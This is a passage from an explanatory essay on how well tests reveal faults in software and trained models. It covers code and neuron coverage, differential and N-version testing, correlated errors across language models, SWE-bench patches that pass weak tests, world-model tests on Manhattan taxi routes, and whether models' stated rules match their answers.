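The model flagged 5,083 behaviours as untested. Paul and Holmes checked a sample by hand and estimated that 71% of the flags were correct, so at least 17.5% of the listed behaviours had no test. Even tests that ran 99.6% of one library's lines missed about 9% of its behaviours. On four of the libraries, tests from two automatic generators missed more behaviours than the developers' tests did.

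The share of a method's code that the tests ran was barely correlated with the share of its behaviours that they checked (rank correlation 0.11). The correlation was somewhat stronger for mutation scores (0.38). Of the methods with every line covered, 38.2% had at least one flagged gap, as did 29.6% of those with a perfect mutation score. The true shares are probably lower, since some flags were false alarms.

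An untested behaviour may still work correctly, but five of these gaps led the researchers to inconsistencies that the libraries' developers then fixed. This method could also catch the missing test for the leap-year function if the function's documentation mentioned century years. It would help much less with the pneumonia classifier, because nobody would have thought to document that the classifier should ignore a metal token in the scan.

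### From lines of code to neurons

Full code coverage is very weak evidence that tests have exercised everything a neural network has learned. For every input, the program that runs the network multiplies numbers by weights, adds the results and applies a simple function. What the network has learned is in the weights. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) showed this in *DeepXplore* with 15 networks for tasks such as recognising images, steering a car and detecting malware. For every network, ten random test inputs ran all of the code.

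They proposed neuron coverage instead. A neuron is one of the network's small computing units, and a test activates it if its output is above some threshold t. For a test set T,

neuron coverage = (number of neurons with an output above t for at least one input in T) / (number of neurons).

The ten inputs that had run all the code activated at most 33.1% of a network's neurons, and only 0.3% in one large image classifier. Here a neuron counts as activated if its output, scaled to run from 0 to 1, is above t = 0.75.

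This measure treats a neuron as covered after a single high output. A finer criterion, k-multisection neuron coverage, measures how much of each neuron's range the tests have used. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) explains that the tester records each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data, divides that range into k equal sections, and counts the sections across all neurons that contain at least one test output. Suppose a neuron's outputs ranged from 0 to 10 in training, and three tests give 1, 1.5 and 9. The neuron counts as covered if the threshold is 5, but if its range is divided into five sections, the tests have reached only two of them.

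Pei and colleagues argued that each neuron tends to detect its own feature of the input, so a neuron that no test activates is like a rule that was never tested. In a network with 268 neurons that reads handwritten digits, each image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, and two images of different digits shared 46. This supports the idea that active neurons reflect the kind of input.

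It doesn't show that activating more neurons exposes more errors. In Pei and colleagues' own hypothetical example, a network that tells faces from cars wrongly classifies a face with a red nose as a car. Ordinary tests would rarely include such a face. But a picture of an ordinary face activates the "nose" neuron and a picture of a red car activates the "red" neuron, so the tests can cover both neurons without ever testing the two features together.

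Pei and colleagues' experiments with generated tests also suggest that neuron coverage is linked more to the variety of tests than to the number of errors found. They altered images of digits until several networks disagreed about them, both with and without a preference for changes that activated new neurons. With the preference, the altered images differed more from the originals, but there were fewer of them (776 instead of 871 in the first of three runs). Pei and colleagues reasonably point out that many disagreements can have the same cause, so a smaller and more varied collection may be more useful, but they did not count the separate causes.

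### The case against neuron coverage

Critics soon questioned the analogy with code. Li, Ma and colleagues argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) that adversarial examples, inputs deliberately altered to cause mistakes, are spread throughout the regions that these criteria define. Tools that seek high coverage may therefore find errors because they search for adversarial examples, not because of the coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported that coverage was only weakly related to robustness.

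In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated test sets designed to increase neuron coverage. The sets with higher coverage detected fewer defects, looked less natural and were more biased towards particular answers.

Neuron coverage can also be too easy to complete. Pei and colleagues' tool activated every neuron it targeted by altering 6 to 35 starting inputs, depending on the task, although they left out some layers that were hard to activate. The ordinary test set for their PDF malware detectors already activated all the neurons, yet the detectors still misclassified about 4% of the files in it. Once a test suite reaches 100% coverage, the measure can't show what to test next.

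Most of these experiments used image classifiers. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tried neuron coverage and several newer criteria on transformers, including BERT, GPT-2 and a version of LLaMA with 7 billion parameters. They added noise to ordinary inputs and separated the altered inputs that caused a wrong answer from those that didn't. If coverage were sensitive to errors, the inputs that caused wrong answers should have raised it noticeably more, but the difference was only 0.32%. Most of the added coverage came from the inputs being new.

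The criteria were better at measuring variety. Coverage reflected how widely the inputs were spread in 26 of 33 combinations that Ren and colleagues tried, and how evenly they were divided between categories in 30 of 33. Using coverage to guide test generation increased the number of inputs that caused errors by only 3% to 5%. The study included newer criteria that measure how neurons vary together or influence one another, so the weakness isn't limited to the original measure. But the largest model in the study dates from 2023 and is small by current standards.

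### Features and written requirements

Counting more meaningful units than neurons, such as the features found by a sparse autoencoder, might work better. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Less is Enough* (2026) counts a feature as covered if at least one example activates it, and measures what share of the task-relevant features a set of examples covers. It also shows that grouping similar examples into clusters is a poor substitute, because a cluster can count as covered even though one of its features is still missing.

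That work uses coverage to decide what training data to generate, so it isn't evidence that tests covering more features find more errors. The difficulty with the small machines could also arise here. Suppose a model had a feature that was active whenever a hypothesis used only words from the premise. An ordinary pair on which word overlap gives the right answer would cover that feature by activating it. To expose the shortcut, the tests must include a pair that activates the feature but on which word overlap gives the wrong answer.

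Another approach starts with written requirements, as Paul and Holmes did. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) proposes a way to check whether a test suite T addresses each requirement in a prompt. A language model first rates how unexpected the tests are, given all the requirements R. It then rates them again with one requirement, Rᵢ, emphasised. The tests cover Rᵢ if

H(T | R with Rᵢ emphasised) − H(T | R) < τ,

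where H is entropy, used here as a measure of surprise, and τ is a threshold of zero or below. For the leap-year function, emphasising the rule about century years should make a test on 1900 less surprising, but it should make little difference to a test on 2023.

This measure can show that a suite has no test for a requirement, which neuron coverage can't do. But it depends on how well the language model judges coverage and on whether the prompt is complete. A requirement counts as covered if at least one test appears to address it. A single century year might be enough, and a system could get that year right and another century year wrong.

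### An adequacy measure that does predict errors

The strongest evidence that an adequacy measure can predict what a test set will find comes from Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023), in *TEASMA*. They use each network's training data to work out what a score means for that network, rather than assuming it means the same for every network.

The researchers first need to define a fault, since a network's wrong answer can't be traced to a faulty line of code. They collect the training images that the network misclassifies and group those with similar features into clusters. Each cluster counts as one fault, and a test set detects it if it includes at least one image from the cluster. A test set that includes images from 30 of a network's 40 clusters has a fault detection rate of 0.75.

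Next, they draw many random subsets of the training images, of widely varying sizes. They calculate each subset's fault detection rate and adequacy score, then fit a curve across all the subsets that predicts the rate from the score. A tester can then calculate the score of a new test set and use the curve to estimate its fault detection rate, with a margin of error, before anyone labels the images.

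Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tried four adequacy scores. One was a mutation score, based on mutants made by editing the trained network. Two were forms of surprise coverage, which measures how unusual each test is compared with the training data and checks whether the tests include many degrees of surprise. The last, input distribution coverage, uses a second network to summarise each image as a short list of numbers and checks how many combinations of values the tests reach.

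They evaluated these scores on eight pairings of a network with an image collection, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. The mutation score predicted the actual rates best, with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, and accounted for at least 94% of their variation in every pairing. Input distribution coverage and the better form of surprise coverage accounted for at least 90%, with typical errors of 0.18 and 0.17. The other form of surprise coverage did not predict well.

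The curves were often far from straight and differed greatly between networks. A mutation score of 0.8 could therefore mean different things for two networks, so a tester could not interpret it without the calibration. Some of the predictive power may also come from the size of the subset, since a larger subset tends to kill more mutants and include images from more clusters.

These results apply to one kind of fault, groups of similar training images that the network gets wrong. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues assume that the test images come from a similar distribution to the training images. If they do, the method can help a tester decide whether a test set is varied enough to reveal the network's ordinary mistakes.

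A successful shortcut produces few such mistakes. The network that told stars from moons by their location did very well on pictures with the usual arrangement, so its reliance on location would not appear as a cluster of errors. The pneumonia classifier would have made some mistakes on scans from familiar hospitals, and those could form clusters. But a test set could include a scan from every cluster, and so have a perfect fault detection rate, without any scan from a new hospital.

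## What can be learned by comparing two systems' answers?

A tester who has two systems for the same task can give both the same input and see whether the outputs match. William McKeeman described this method, differential testing, in 1998, after several years of using it on compilers at Digital Equipment Corporation. A compiler turns the code that people write into instructions that a computer can run. Testing one thoroughly takes thousands of randomly generated programs, and nobody can say what each should output. Comparing two compilers lets a tester find errors without knowing the correct outputs. As *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) explains, if the same program gives different outputs after two compilers have translated it, one of the compilers is wrong.

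For example, the GCC compiler that came with one release of Ubuntu Linux mistranslated a short function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so the compiled function returned true. The standard version of GCC, without Ubuntu's changes, did not have this fault, so a tester could find the fault by comparing the two.

When two systems give different answers, at least one must be wrong, provided that only one output is correct. The C standard leaves some operations undefined, so two correct compilers can treat them differently, and testers have to keep them out of test programs. The assumption fails more often for language models, since two chatbots can write different but equally good summaries of an article.

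The tester still has to find an input on which the two systems disagree. The even-number machine and its lookalike, which rejects only strings with exactly one 1, disagree on 49% of ten-symbol strings, so ten random ones will almost certainly reveal a difference. But a tester could try all 56 strings with at most two 1s without finding a difference.

When the machines disagree, as on 111, the tester has to count the 1s to work out which one is right. Comparing the machines still saves a lot of effort, because the tester has to do this only for the strings on which they disagree.

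### When two systems fail together

If both machines were copies of the lookalike, they would agree on 111 and both be wrong. Agreement is good evidence only if the two systems tend to fail on different inputs.

Engineers compare programs' outputs in N-version programming, which dates from 1978 according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most versions give. With three versions, two can outvote one that fails.

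Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They ran a million tests on 27 versions of one program, written at two universities from the same specification. Each version was extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than if their failures had been independent.

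A short calculation shows how this can happen even if the programmers never speak to each other. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input x. Two separately written versions both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var(θ(X)).

The first term on the right is the product of the two failure rates. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is above zero whenever some inputs are harder than others. Suppose a version fails on one input in 1,000 on average. If all inputs are equally hard, two versions will fail together on one in a million. But if all the failures fall within the hardest 1% of inputs, where a version fails one time in ten, two versions will fail together on one input in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often. Even then, a second version is still worth having.

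Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson said their critics had described the work inaccurately. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990), Brilliant, Knight and Leveson studied the faults in the 27 versions and stood by the original finding. Nearly two decades after the experiment, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) still described fault correlation as a matter of debate.

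Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software that lives depend on, no feasible experiment can show that two versions fail independently at the reliability required. They also argue that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it. To show with 95% confidence that two versions fail together on at most one input in a billion, a tester would need about three billion random tests without a joint failure.

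Shared errors also limit what comparison can reveal about trained models. If each question has one right answer, at least one model is wrong whenever two disagree, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. Two of the 100 BERT copies disagreed on 6.9% of ordinary MNLI pairs on average, which implies an error rate of at least 3.5%. The actual error rate was about 16%, so the copies shared most of their mistakes.

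### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Language models have made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program, and Shape of Code reports that people have started experimenting with this again. Developers also use one language model to judge another's answers. Both practices work better if the models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. This happened more often when the models shared a developer or base architecture, and when both were accurate. A tester who compares the two most accurate models may therefore get a pair whose mistakes overlap more than usual.

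Some of this overlap could come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a way to correct for that. Each model answers every question five times. The researchers count how often a pair of models gives the same wrong answer, then compare that with how often the remaining models share a wrong answer on the same questions.

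On the multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models picking at random from three wrong options would match only a third of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model (90.5%). Weaker models in the vote probably explain part of that gap, so it doesn't measure shared mistakes alone.

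*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found similar results for forecasts. Models from three companies (GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini) estimated the probability of 568 events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training made almost no difference. However, even excellent forecasters will make similar errors when something unlikely happens, so a high correlation doesn't show that the models share a faulty method. The human figures also come from earlier research, so the comparison is less exact.

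Models from different companies are likely to share shortcuts because they learn from much of the same public text, and some also learn from other models' outputs. If a coincidence in that text makes a shortcut work, every model trained on the text may learn it.

On the HANS pairs with the subject and object swapped, comparing the worst BERT copy with the best would have revealed a disagreement about two thirds of the time. But on the passive sentences, any two copies gave the same wrong answer at least 92% of the time, so a tester who looked only for disagreements would have missed most of the errors there.

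### Training models to disagree

If models trained in the ordinary way all learn the same shortcut, a tester can try to force other models to learn something else. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, trained several models at once on the same data and penalised them for relying on the same features as one another. They aimed to detect underspecification and partly correct it.

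The penalty uses each model's input gradient, a list of numbers that gives how much the model's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. If two models f and g have gradients ∇f(x) and ∇g(x) on an image x, the penalty is

cos²(∇f(x), ∇g(x)),

the squared cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if the models respond to exactly the same changes in the image, and 0 if their gradients are at right angles.

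On its own, this penalty is too easy to satisfy. Each model can rely on a different handful of pixels, and the models then count as different without having learned anything useful. Teney and colleagues therefore added a second penalty for sensitivity to changes that don't occur in natural images. They trained another model on unlabelled images to find out which changes are natural.

The method was tested on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. Each picture belonged to one of two classes, such as pullover or coat. In the training collages, all four pictures matched the label, so a model could use any of them. In each of four test sets, only one kind of picture still matched the label and the others were random. The table shows the best score among eight models on each test set, where guessing would score 50%.

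| Training method | Handwritten digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Both penalties | 97% | 85% | 61% | 62% |
| Both penalties, then fine-tuning | 100% | 91% | 81% | 67% |
| Training on collages like those in the test set | 100% | 92% | 81% | 69% |

All eight ordinary models relied only on the handwritten digit, so they would have agreed with one another on almost any collage, including those where the digit was misleading. Models trained with the penalties used different pictures, so they would disagree when the pictures pointed to different labels. A tester could notice these disagreements without suspecting that the digit was a shortcut.

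But the tester needs some images in which the features conflict. Teney and colleagues' unlabelled collages included every combination of the four pictures. If the digit and the clothing had always matched in those too, the models could have relied on different pictures without ever giving different answers. Disagreement also doesn't show which model follows the intended rule. The scores in the table assume that someone can pick the best model for each test set.

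The researchers also tried the method on images of tissue that might contain a tumour. The training and test images came from different hospitals. An ordinary classifier was right on 68.4% of the test images, while the best of 12 classifiers trained to differ was right on 82.5%. Others did worse than the ordinary one, and accuracy on images from the training hospitals did not show which classifiers would do better. Ranking them required someone to label test images, but about 1% of the images, fewer than 1,000, were enough for an almost perfect ranking.

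At about the same time, two other groups proposed related methods that train a pair of models to disagree as much as possible on images unlike the training data. Teney and colleagues point out that two models are too few for the collages, which have four useful features. For computer code, testers can now ask a language model to write wrong alternatives directly.

### Patches that pass the tests

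SWE-bench is a widely used test of how well AI systems fix software. Each task gives the system a real problem report from an open-source project, and the system has to write a patch, or change to the project's code. The patch passes if the project's tests succeed. Researchers can also compare the patch with the developers' own fix.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) made this comparison for 877 patches from three AI tools. The patches had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks checked by human reviewers. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the problem. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed.

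The researchers then used PatchDiff to look for further differences. A language model reads the AI's patch and the reference patch and writes tests that should succeed with one and fail with the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times with each patch to exclude unreliable tests. It found a difference for 29.6% of the passing patches. Two standard test generators, which try to run as much code as possible rather than to separate two patches, found none in the 133 cases where the researchers could compare the methods.

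One task concerned a mathematics library that rejects points with imaginary coordinates. When a certain setting was off, it also wrongly rejected points with ordinary coordinates. The reference patch corrected the check, while the AI's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off. Both patches accept ordinary points, so both pass the original tests. With the setting off, a point with an imaginary coordinate is a distinguishing input, because only the reference patch rejects it.

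A patch that differs from the reference isn't always wrong. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and found that 22 were wrong and 4 were correct. They could not decide about the other 51 because the task description did not say which behaviour was wanted. For example, one patch left a figure without its drawing canvas after someone saved and reloaded it, while the reference kept the canvas available, and the description did not mention this.

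The researchers used the 22 wrong patches and those that failed the projects' other tests to estimate that at least 11% of all passing patches were wrong, and that these had raised the tools' scores by about 6 percentage points. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the share would be about 31%. Neither the 11% nor the 31% includes wrong patches for which PatchDiff found no difference.

The number of wrong patches researchers find depends greatly on how they search. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests and repaired a program that misread test results, and found 169 patches in SWE-bench Verified that should not have passed. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, searched more aggressively. They had a language model write patches that passed the existing tests but were subtly wrong, then write new tests to reject them. Three language models voted on whether each new patch was wrong. If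 a test rejected a patch that the models had voted correct, the researchers had a model loosen the test.

The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed, or about 20%. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. UTBoost's tests had lowered the same system's score by only one point.

In one task, 25 patches left out the same step, converting the password to text. They all passed the original test because its password was already text. Comparing any of them with the reference on other kinds of password would have exposed the omission, but comparing them with one another would not. It is less clear that all 25 should fail, because the task, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, asked for a different way of passing the password to another program and did not mention passwords in other formats.

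METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that project maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions (*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026). Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR notes that the AI, unlike a human developer, had no chance to respond to feedback. Maintainers can also reject a patch that works perfectly because the code is hard to read, so this figure isn't an estimate of how many patches behave wrongly.

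### What happened to the benchmarks

OpenAI produced SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) mainly describes tests that are too strict, the opposite of the fault Wang and colleagues found. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that one of the company's models did not consistently solve, and found serious problems with the tests or descriptions in 59.4% of them. Often the tests rejected correct patches, for example because they required a function name that the description never mentioned. This doesn't conflict with Wang and colleagues' findings, because OpenAI reviewed tasks that a model often failed, where overly strict tests are more likely to turn up than weak ones.

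OpenAI also found that every leading model it tried could reproduce parts of some tasks from memory, sometimes including the reference patch. A patch copied from memory behaves exactly like the reference, so comparing their behaviour can't show that the model never worked out the problem.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. The problem human reviewers cited most often, in 9.4% of all the tasks, was weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks after either review, and argues that every leaderboard should come with a record of such checks.

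Researchers have also begun to evaluate test suites against several patches. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) collects correct and incorrect patches for the same problem and scores a test suite by how well it separates them. This score comes close to measuring whether the suite is adequate relative to a set of alternatives. Including several correct patches matters because, if the reference were the only one, a suite that rejected everything else would get a perfect score.

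### Comparing a system with itself

A tester with only one system can compare that system's answers on related inputs, a method known as metamorphic testing. For example, because sin(π − x) = sin x for every x, a tester can run a program that calculates sines on 1.234 and on π − 1.234. If the results differ by more than rounding error, the program is wrong, and the tester doesn't need to know the sine of 1.234 to find this out. However, a program that always returns 0 would also pass this test.

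The same method works on compilers. A tester can take a program and an input, then delete some code that doesn't run on that input. Both versions should give the same output on that input, so if their outputs differ after compilation, the compiler has made a mistake.

Under the even-number rule, adding a 1 to a string always reverses the verdict. The lookalike fails this test because it accepts both 11 and 111. Reordering the symbols never changes the verdict under the rule, and the lookalike passes every reordering test because its verdict also depends only on the number of 1s.

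## Can tests be designed to expose a particular shortcut?

Without waiting for two systems to disagree, a tester who suspects a particular shortcut can write down its rule, find inputs where that rule and the intended one give different answers, and run the system on them. For the even-number machine and its lookalike, the shortest such input is 111. HANS uses the same method to test for a word-overlap shortcut.

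The suite should also include similar inputs on which the intended rule and the shortcut give the same answer. A model that fails on sentences with the subject and object swapped might be relying on word overlap, or it might just be bad at sentences of that kind. A model relying on word overlap would fail only where the two rules differ, while one that is bad at these sentences would also do poorly where they agree.

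A test can be designed to expose a particular shortcut only if someone has thought of that shortcut. Researchers have tried to avoid this limitation by building tests from the intended rule alone, or by asking the model to state the rule it used.

### States that differ only much later

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) took the first approach in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They asked whether a model trained on sequences, such as the moves of a game, had learned the rules behind them. They studied cases where those rules form a finite-state machine, so each sequence leads to a known state, such as a board position, that determines which moves are legal next. The usual test checks whether the model's next move is legal.

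In a simplified version of Connect 4, a model can do well on this test without having learned anything about the board. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if the column still has room. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, each can hold any number of discs from 0 to 1,000, so all seven have room in (1000/1001)⁷ of the possible positions, or 99.3%. In those positions, a model that picks a column at random always makes a legal move.

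The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about finite-state machines, suggests a better test. If a machine has no redundant states, then for any two of its states, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. That continuation may be very long. For example, suppose each column of a game board holds 1,000 discs, and one board is empty while another has a single disc in the first column. Any sequence of up to 999 moves is legal on both. The shortest sequence that separates them is 1,000 discs in the first column, because the last disc doesn't fit on the second board. Checking the next move, or even the next hundred, can't show whether a model treats these boards differently.

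Vafa and colleagues therefore compare whole continuations. The boundary between states q₁ and q₂ is the set of continuations that are legal from q₁ but become illegal from q₂ at their last step. A model counts as accepting a continuation after a sequence s if it gives every step a probability above a threshold, which was 1% in the taxi experiment. What the model accepts after s₁ but not after s₂ gives the model's own boundary between the two sequences. They then use two kinds of measure:

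- Compression takes two sequences that lead to the same state. The same continuations are legal after both, so the model's boundary should be empty. The pair scores 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't.
- Distinction takes two sequences that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after s₁ and not after s₂. Precision is the share of the model's boundary that really is legal from q₁ and illegal from q₂.

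A tester needs to measure both compression and distinction. The random Connect 4 model accepts every move after every sequence, so its compression is perfect, but its distinction recall is zero.

The same idea exposes the lookalike of the even-number machine. Under the intended rule, the empty string and 11 lead to the same state, so if the same symbols are added to each, the machine should accept both results or reject both. Adding a 1 to each produces 1, which the lookalike rejects, and 111, which it accepts. The tester needs to know the intended machine to choose this pair, but doesn't need to have thought of the lookalike.

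### The Manhattan taxi experiment

Vafa and colleagues tried these measures on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They used the start and end points of real taxi rides to generate routes, and wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. Each state consists of the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million states. They trained transformers on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to street lengths to imitate traffic, and random walks.

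On the usual test, all three models chose a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers asked for complete routes, 97% of those from the shortest-path model were the shortest possible. Results on the other measures were less favourable. In the detour test, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's turn with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination.

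| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, detours at 1% of turns | Valid routes, detours at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Altered shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 74% |

The random-walk model did much better than the others, perhaps because its training routes were more varied. It was also trained on far more routes, 91 million compared with 2.9 million shortest paths. Yet in half the cases where two routes led to the same place, it still accepted different continuations after them.

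The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. They used real streets wherever possible and added false ones only when a route could not be drawn without them. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have needed flyovers to pass over others. A few random errors would not explain this, because the map came out much closer to the real one when the researchers corrupted correct routes at the model's error rate. They concluded that the model was very far from having recovered the street map.

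Later work on the same benchmark has raised the scores somewhat. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a model to predict its next internal state as well as the next turn, which gave a compression of 0.71, compared with 0.65 for ordinary training. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) trained models to predict several turns at once. This made them treat routes to the same state more alike, but slightly lowered distinction precision. A further change to the training reduced this trade-off.

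### Was the map really incoherent?

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's internal activity and reached a different conclusion about its map. They found a pattern of activity for each intersection, and for 99.6% of the intersections, these patterns revealed the taxi's position at least 90% of the time. To test whether the model uses the patterns, they edited its activity so that it represented the taxi at a different intersection next to the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model then chose the correct turn from the new position in more than half the trials.

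The model also appears to have learned the streets. When the researchers inserted the pattern for one intersection and supplied a turn, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew the most for 76.6% of streets.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal turns to errors in how the model represents the taxi's position. The patterns for thousands of intersections overlap. When a route has already been long and the destination is still far away, which almost never happens in training, the signal for the true position weakens. The pattern for another intersection can then become stronger than that signal, and the model outputs a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's true position. The test routes used to draw the map made this more likely because their start and destination were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training.

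The low compression score has a similar explanation. In all 146 inspected pairs of routes to the same intersection, the model had the right position at the end of both routes, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures arose later, during the continuations. Moving the destination further away without changing the initial routes lowered compression from 0.98 to 0.17. Artificially strengthening the signal for the correct position raised it from 0.52 to 0.69.

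The random-walk model still breaks the intended rule by making illegal turns on long routes, and the 2024 tests correctly counted this as a failure. But either a wrong map or a good map with poor tracking could explain the illegal turns, and the outputs alone did not show which it was. For the two models trained on shortest paths, the internal evidence better supports the original diagnosis, because position was that easy to read for only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections.

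A designed test can therefore give stronger evidence against the intended rule than for any particular alternative. If a system fails in the way a suspected shortcut predicts, the tester still has to ask what else predicts the same failures.

### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

Language models can also describe the rule they are following. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked for such descriptions in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles built around simple concepts such as "inside" and "above". Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

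The researchers tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all from 2025, and compared them with people who had solved the puzzles as pictures. When the models received the grids as text, with a number for each colour, o3 got 77.1% right, while the people got 73.0%. Claude scored 60.2%, or 72.5% if correct answers in the wrong format are counted.

The researchers then judged whether each stated rule captured the intended concept, fitted the examples in some unintended way, or didn't fit them at all. One puzzle shows a row of colours, each represented by an arbitrary number, and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them and take the second smallest. This fits all the examples and gives the right answer, but it relies on the order of numbers that are only labels.

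The table shows the results when the models could also run Python code. The second column gives the share of correct answers that came with an unintended or incorrect rule.

| Model | Correct answers, text | Of these, unintended or incorrect rule | Correct answers, images | Intended rule stated, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
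| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

About 7% of people's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. This comparison is rough because about 19% of the rules people gave with correct answers could not be classified, and because people saw pictures and so had no colour numbers to exploit. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might take some of the same shortcuts if they had to work from the numbers.

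With images, by contrast, the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, often because they misread the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. A tester who looked only at the answers would have overestimated how often the models found the intended concept in text and underestimated it in images.

### Is a stated rule evidence of the mechanism?

A model could produce its answer using one rule and describe another. Beger and colleagues therefore checked whether each output grid matched what the stated rule would produce. The grids matched in more than 90% of cases for every model, with both text and images, and in 98.1% for o3 with text.

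How much this match proves depends on whether the answer is correct. In the puzzle about the middle colour, Claude's rule and the intended rule give the same output, so the grid would match the stated rule whichever one Claude had used. The same is true whenever an unintended rule leads to a correct answer, which is the case of interest. A wrong grid that matches the stated rule is better evidence, because a model that used some other rule would be unlikely to make the same mistake by chance.

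The descriptions also vary between runs. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 test grids, the stated rule fell into the same category all three times for only about 55% of the grids. Either the models used different rules on different runs, or they described the same rule differently.

A model can describe a concept correctly and still fail to use it correctly. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts, such as particular rhyme schemes and ideas from game theory. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. But when asked to write or edit an example of a concept they had defined correctly, the models failed about 40% of the time.

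In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) ran a stricter version with newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 400 puzzles from ARC, the collection that inspired ConceptARC. The models had to write each rule as a program, which the researchers could run. In separate conversations, the models also had to use the rule in other ways, such as judging whether new examples followed it. When the program was correct but another answer was wrong, the program and the answer agreed 21.1% of the time. Low agreement is expected in these cases, because a wrong answer can agree with a correct program only if the program has a fault that the checks missed. Still, the results confirm that a model can write a rule correctly in one conversation and break it in another.

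It seems safest to treat a stated rule as a hypothesis and test it. Claude's rule about the second smallest number predicts a wrong answer if someone changes the colours so that the middle one has the largest number. If Claude gave that wrong answer, it would be much better evidence that Claude used the rule than the description alone. If Claude gave the right answer, it probably didn't solve the puzzle the way it described. The description is useful either way, because few testers would have thought of that shortcut themselves.

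### One rule, many inputs

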